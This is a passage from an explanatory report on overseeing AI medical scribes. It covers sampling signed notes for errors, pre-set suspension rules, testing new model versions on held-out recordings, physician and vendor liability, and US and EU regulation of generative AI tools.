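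After adoption, reviewers check 25 randomly chosen signed notes a week against the recordings. At 15 minutes each, this takes just over six hours. The clinic decides in advance to suspend the scribe if nine or more of 100 notes in a month contain a major error. If the true rate of such notes stays at 4%, this will happen by chance in about 2% of months, or about once every four years. If the rate rises to 10%, the chance of suspension is about 68% within one month and about 90% within two. Many faulty notes could reach patients' records in that time, so the clinic also needs other warnings.

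Staff can flag a mistake in a few seconds with an error-report button in the record system, and patients who read their own notes can also report errors. These reports can't provide an error rate, but they may reveal a new kind of mistake before it appears in a sample. The clinic passes them to the vendor and to other clinics that use the scribe.

The vendor's contract requires notice before any change to the model or its instructions. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that performance can shift when either changes. The clinic keeps 100 recordings with a verified list of the important facts in each, and runs every new version on them before the doctors use it. The vendor never sees the recordings, so it cannot tune the scribe to them. Suppose the old and new versions each make major errors in eight notes, but only two of those notes are the same. The rate is unchanged, but the new version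 makes major errors in six notes where the old one made none. If most of these new errors are omitted allergies, the doctors need to know before they start signing its drafts.

The clinic also writes down what would end or interrupt the scribe's use:

- After a suspension, reviewers check another 200 recently signed notes. If more than 12 contain a major error, the rate is worse than the 6% in the doctors' own notes and the clinic ends the contract.
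- If an error in a note seriously harms a patient, the clinic suspends the scribe until it knows whether the same fault could recur.
- If the vendor changes the model without notice, the clinic returns to handwritten notes until it has tested the new version.
- If doctors no longer save time once the clinic counts editing and sampling, it stops using the scribe even if the notes are accurate.

The extra 200 notes reduce the risk of ending a good contract because of one unlucky month. Setting the limits before adoption matters because a clinic that has paid for a scribe and whose doctors are used to it will be tempted to explain away bad results.

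### Who answers for an error

US doctors answer to their state medical boards, which the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents. FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) makes the physician "ultimately responsible" for using AI and accountable for any harm. Doctors must review records created with AI and should be ready to explain why they followed or departed from a tool's recommendation. Following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. The policy is not binding, but according to JD Supra it indicates how the federation's 71 boards may judge a complaint. It concerns professional discipline, and courts decide separately whether a patient should receive compensation, and from whom.

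The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, also from 2024, lets the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to reread every contract in the set. But lawyers must review the output, including the citations, before filing anything in court. This approach is close to the checking rule, because a good test result is evidence that *p* is low, and a false citation in a court filing can do great harm.

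In the American Medical Association (AMA) survey, physicians' top regulatory priorities were clear rules on liability for errors and monitoring of tools after they go on sale. In its *Policy on Deployment of AI in Healthcare* (2024), the Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME) also asked for insurance that covers AI.

A serious objection to the FSMB's approach is that it can make people responsible for things they cannot realistically check. A doctor who sees 20 patients for 15 minutes each would need another five hours to listen to the recordings. If she reads the drafts instead, she will miss some errors and be accountable for them, even though her employer chose the tool and set her schedule. The hospital and the vendor would have less reason to prevent errors if the blame always fell on her.

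In its policy, the FSMB accepts that some algorithms are too complex for anyone to explain step by step, but still expects a doctor to offer a "reasonable interpretation" of how the tool reached its output. With a language model, that interpretation may be little more than a guess. The FSMB also expects the doctor to explain why acting on the output was sound care for the patient, which a doctor can more realistically do.

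If the vendor bore all responsibility, the doctor could sign an unread note without consequence, and patients would lose a useful check. She was in the room and may be the only person who knows whose kidney transplant the husband and wife were discussing. Laboratories test their equipment and answer for their own mistakes, so doctors can already rely on blood tests that they can't repeat themselves. A similar division for AI would give responsibility to whoever could most easily have prevented the error.

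| Error | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| A note includes a diagnosis that the doctor never made | The doctor who signed it |
| A scribe confuses speakers in interpreted visits, which the clinic never tested | The clinic |
| Omissions double after the vendor changes the model without notice | The vendor |

Courts may not divide liability this way, so a clinic should settle as much as it can in its contract with the vendor. The FSMB supports part of this division, saying that hospitals and others who choose AI tools should train doctors to use them, give them reports on each tool's performance and regularly review whether it works. A hospital that does none of this has a weak claim that its doctors alone are to blame.

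### What regulators require

In the United States, a tool's legal status depends on what it is intended to do. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, sets out four criteria that software advising clinicians must meet to fall outside the definition of a medical device. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as electrocardiograms. It must work from medical information, such as patients' records and clinical guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decision instead of replacing their judgement. It must also let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

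| Software | Status under the guidance |
|---|---|
| Locates a suspected nodule on a scan | Device |
| Gives a doctor a list of asthma treatments and explains the basis for it | Not a device, if it meets all four criteria |
| Predicts a patient's risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device |
| Recommends a treatment directly to a patient | Device, though the FDA does not enforce its requirements for some functions |

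The FDA relaxed its approach this year. Under its 2022 guidance, a tool usually had to offer several options to avoid regulation as a device. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. For example, software may recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. A company whose device doesn't qualify for this exception has to take it through one of the FDA's review routes, unless the device is exempt.

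The evidence required differs sharply between the two categories. 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists the main routes for devices: 510(k) clearance, which depends on similarity to a product already on sale; the "de novo" route for new kinds of lower-risk device; and full premarket approval. Companies do not need the FDA's permission to sell advice tools that are not devices, but the FDA recommends that they describe the data behind the software and the results of validation studies, including any groups in which the software is untested or its performance varies.

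The fourth criterion is a weak safeguard on its own. It depends on whether the software is designed to let a doctor review its reasoning, and a doctor who has all the necessary information can still miss an error. The FDA keeps tools for urgent decisions under device regulation because it is concerned about automation bias and because doctors in a hurry have no time to review the basis for a recommendation. A doctor with 20 notes to sign at the end of the day may be similarly short of time. The agency says that some developers may need to test whether users can review the software's recommendations, but it does not require every developer to do so.

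The rules for generative AI are unsettled. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the US market used it in a regulated way in September 2026, so a hospital that buys an AI scribe cannot assume that the FDA has examined it. The FDA's August discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is explicitly not draft guidance and changes no policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA paper does not explain which generative tools count as devices, and that formal guidance could take months or years.

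The FDA's discussion paper indicates what evidence the agency may want. The agency would judge risk by how far the software directs or takes action and by how much harm a wrong output could do. The manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished product, even if another company supplied the underlying model, by testing it on benchmarks and then in a clinical setting. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes options for the clinical stage, ranging from tests on past cases, to use alongside normal care with the outputs hidden, to prospective studies. The FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect and respond to changes in a model they do not control, for instance through contracts or technical controls.

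The agency is also considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after sale, according to MedTech Dive. This could bring useful tools to patients sooner, but it would be safe only if the monitoring detected problems quickly. Even the clinic that checks 100 notes a month could take two months to notice that its error rate had more than doubled. The American Hospital Association has told the FDA that its monitoring of devices in real use has gaps, and has asked it to update its system for reporting harm to capture problems specific to AI. The FDA had received more than 500 comments on the paper by November, and they gave conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

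Under the European Union's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs a clinical evaluation and an assessment by an independent "notified body" before sale, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring it afterwards. The EU's 2024 AI Act adds requirements for such devices on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, originally due to apply from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these requirements to as late as August 2028, so buyers should confirm the current timetable. A scribe that only documents what people said may fall outside the device rules in Europe too, depending on its intended purpose.

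### Who should do the testing

US and European regulators rely heavily on evidence that manufacturers produce about their own products. Rao, Nwokemodo-Ihejirika and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes Toward Large Language Models in Health Care*, surveyed 335 US health professionals and researchers in early 2025. Two-thirds had no confidence in existing oversight. Asked who should regulate language models in health care, 65% chose professional associations and 29% chose technology companies. The sample was far from representative, since only 1.5% of the people invited replied and all had joined a mailing list about health care innovation. The question was also about regulation rather than testing, and a professional association that writes good rules may still lack the staff to test software.

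The distrust has a sound statistical basis, even if every company is honest. Suppose a company tries ten versions of a scribe, each of which makes a major error in one note in ten. It tests each version on 25 notes. The chance that a given version produces 25 clean notes is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is

1 − (1 − 0.07)¹⁰ ≈ 0.52,

or slightly better than even. The company can then truthfully advertise a scribe that made no major errors in testing. An outside tester who chose one version in advance, or who retested the winner on new notes, would probably discover the real error rate.

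Hospitals also have an interest in the result. A manager who has promised savings from an AI scribe may not want to find faults in it, and doctors who like finishing work earlier may grade it generously. Outside evaluators can be lenient too if the vendor pays them and can choose a different firm next time. A buyer should ask who selected the test cases, whether the vendor could see them beforehand, who graded the outputs, and whether the testers could publish a bad result without the vendor's permission. A vendor's own study with good answers to these questions can be more convincing than a university study without them.

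In the American Medical Association survey, 85% of doctors wanted to be consulted about, or responsible for, adopting AI in their practice. Doctors are well placed to judge which errors matter and which tasks are too risky, but they should not be the only people to evaluate a tool they will use.

No single party can fully test a tool. The vendor knows the system best and can find many faults before anyone else sees it. A regulator can demand evidence and remove a dangerous product from the market, but it can't test every update at every hospital. Only the hospital can find out how the tool performs with its own patients, record system and staff.

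Small clinics could share much of the work. Comparing 300 notes with recordings takes about 75 hours at 15 minutes each, or less than four hours per clinic if 20 clinics divide the task. A professional association could hold the recordings, keep them from vendors and publish the results for each new version. Each clinic would still need to check perhaps 50 of its own notes. If it found no major errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, but a sample that size would probably reveal a serious mismatch, such as a scribe that cannot accurately transcribe speech in the local accent.
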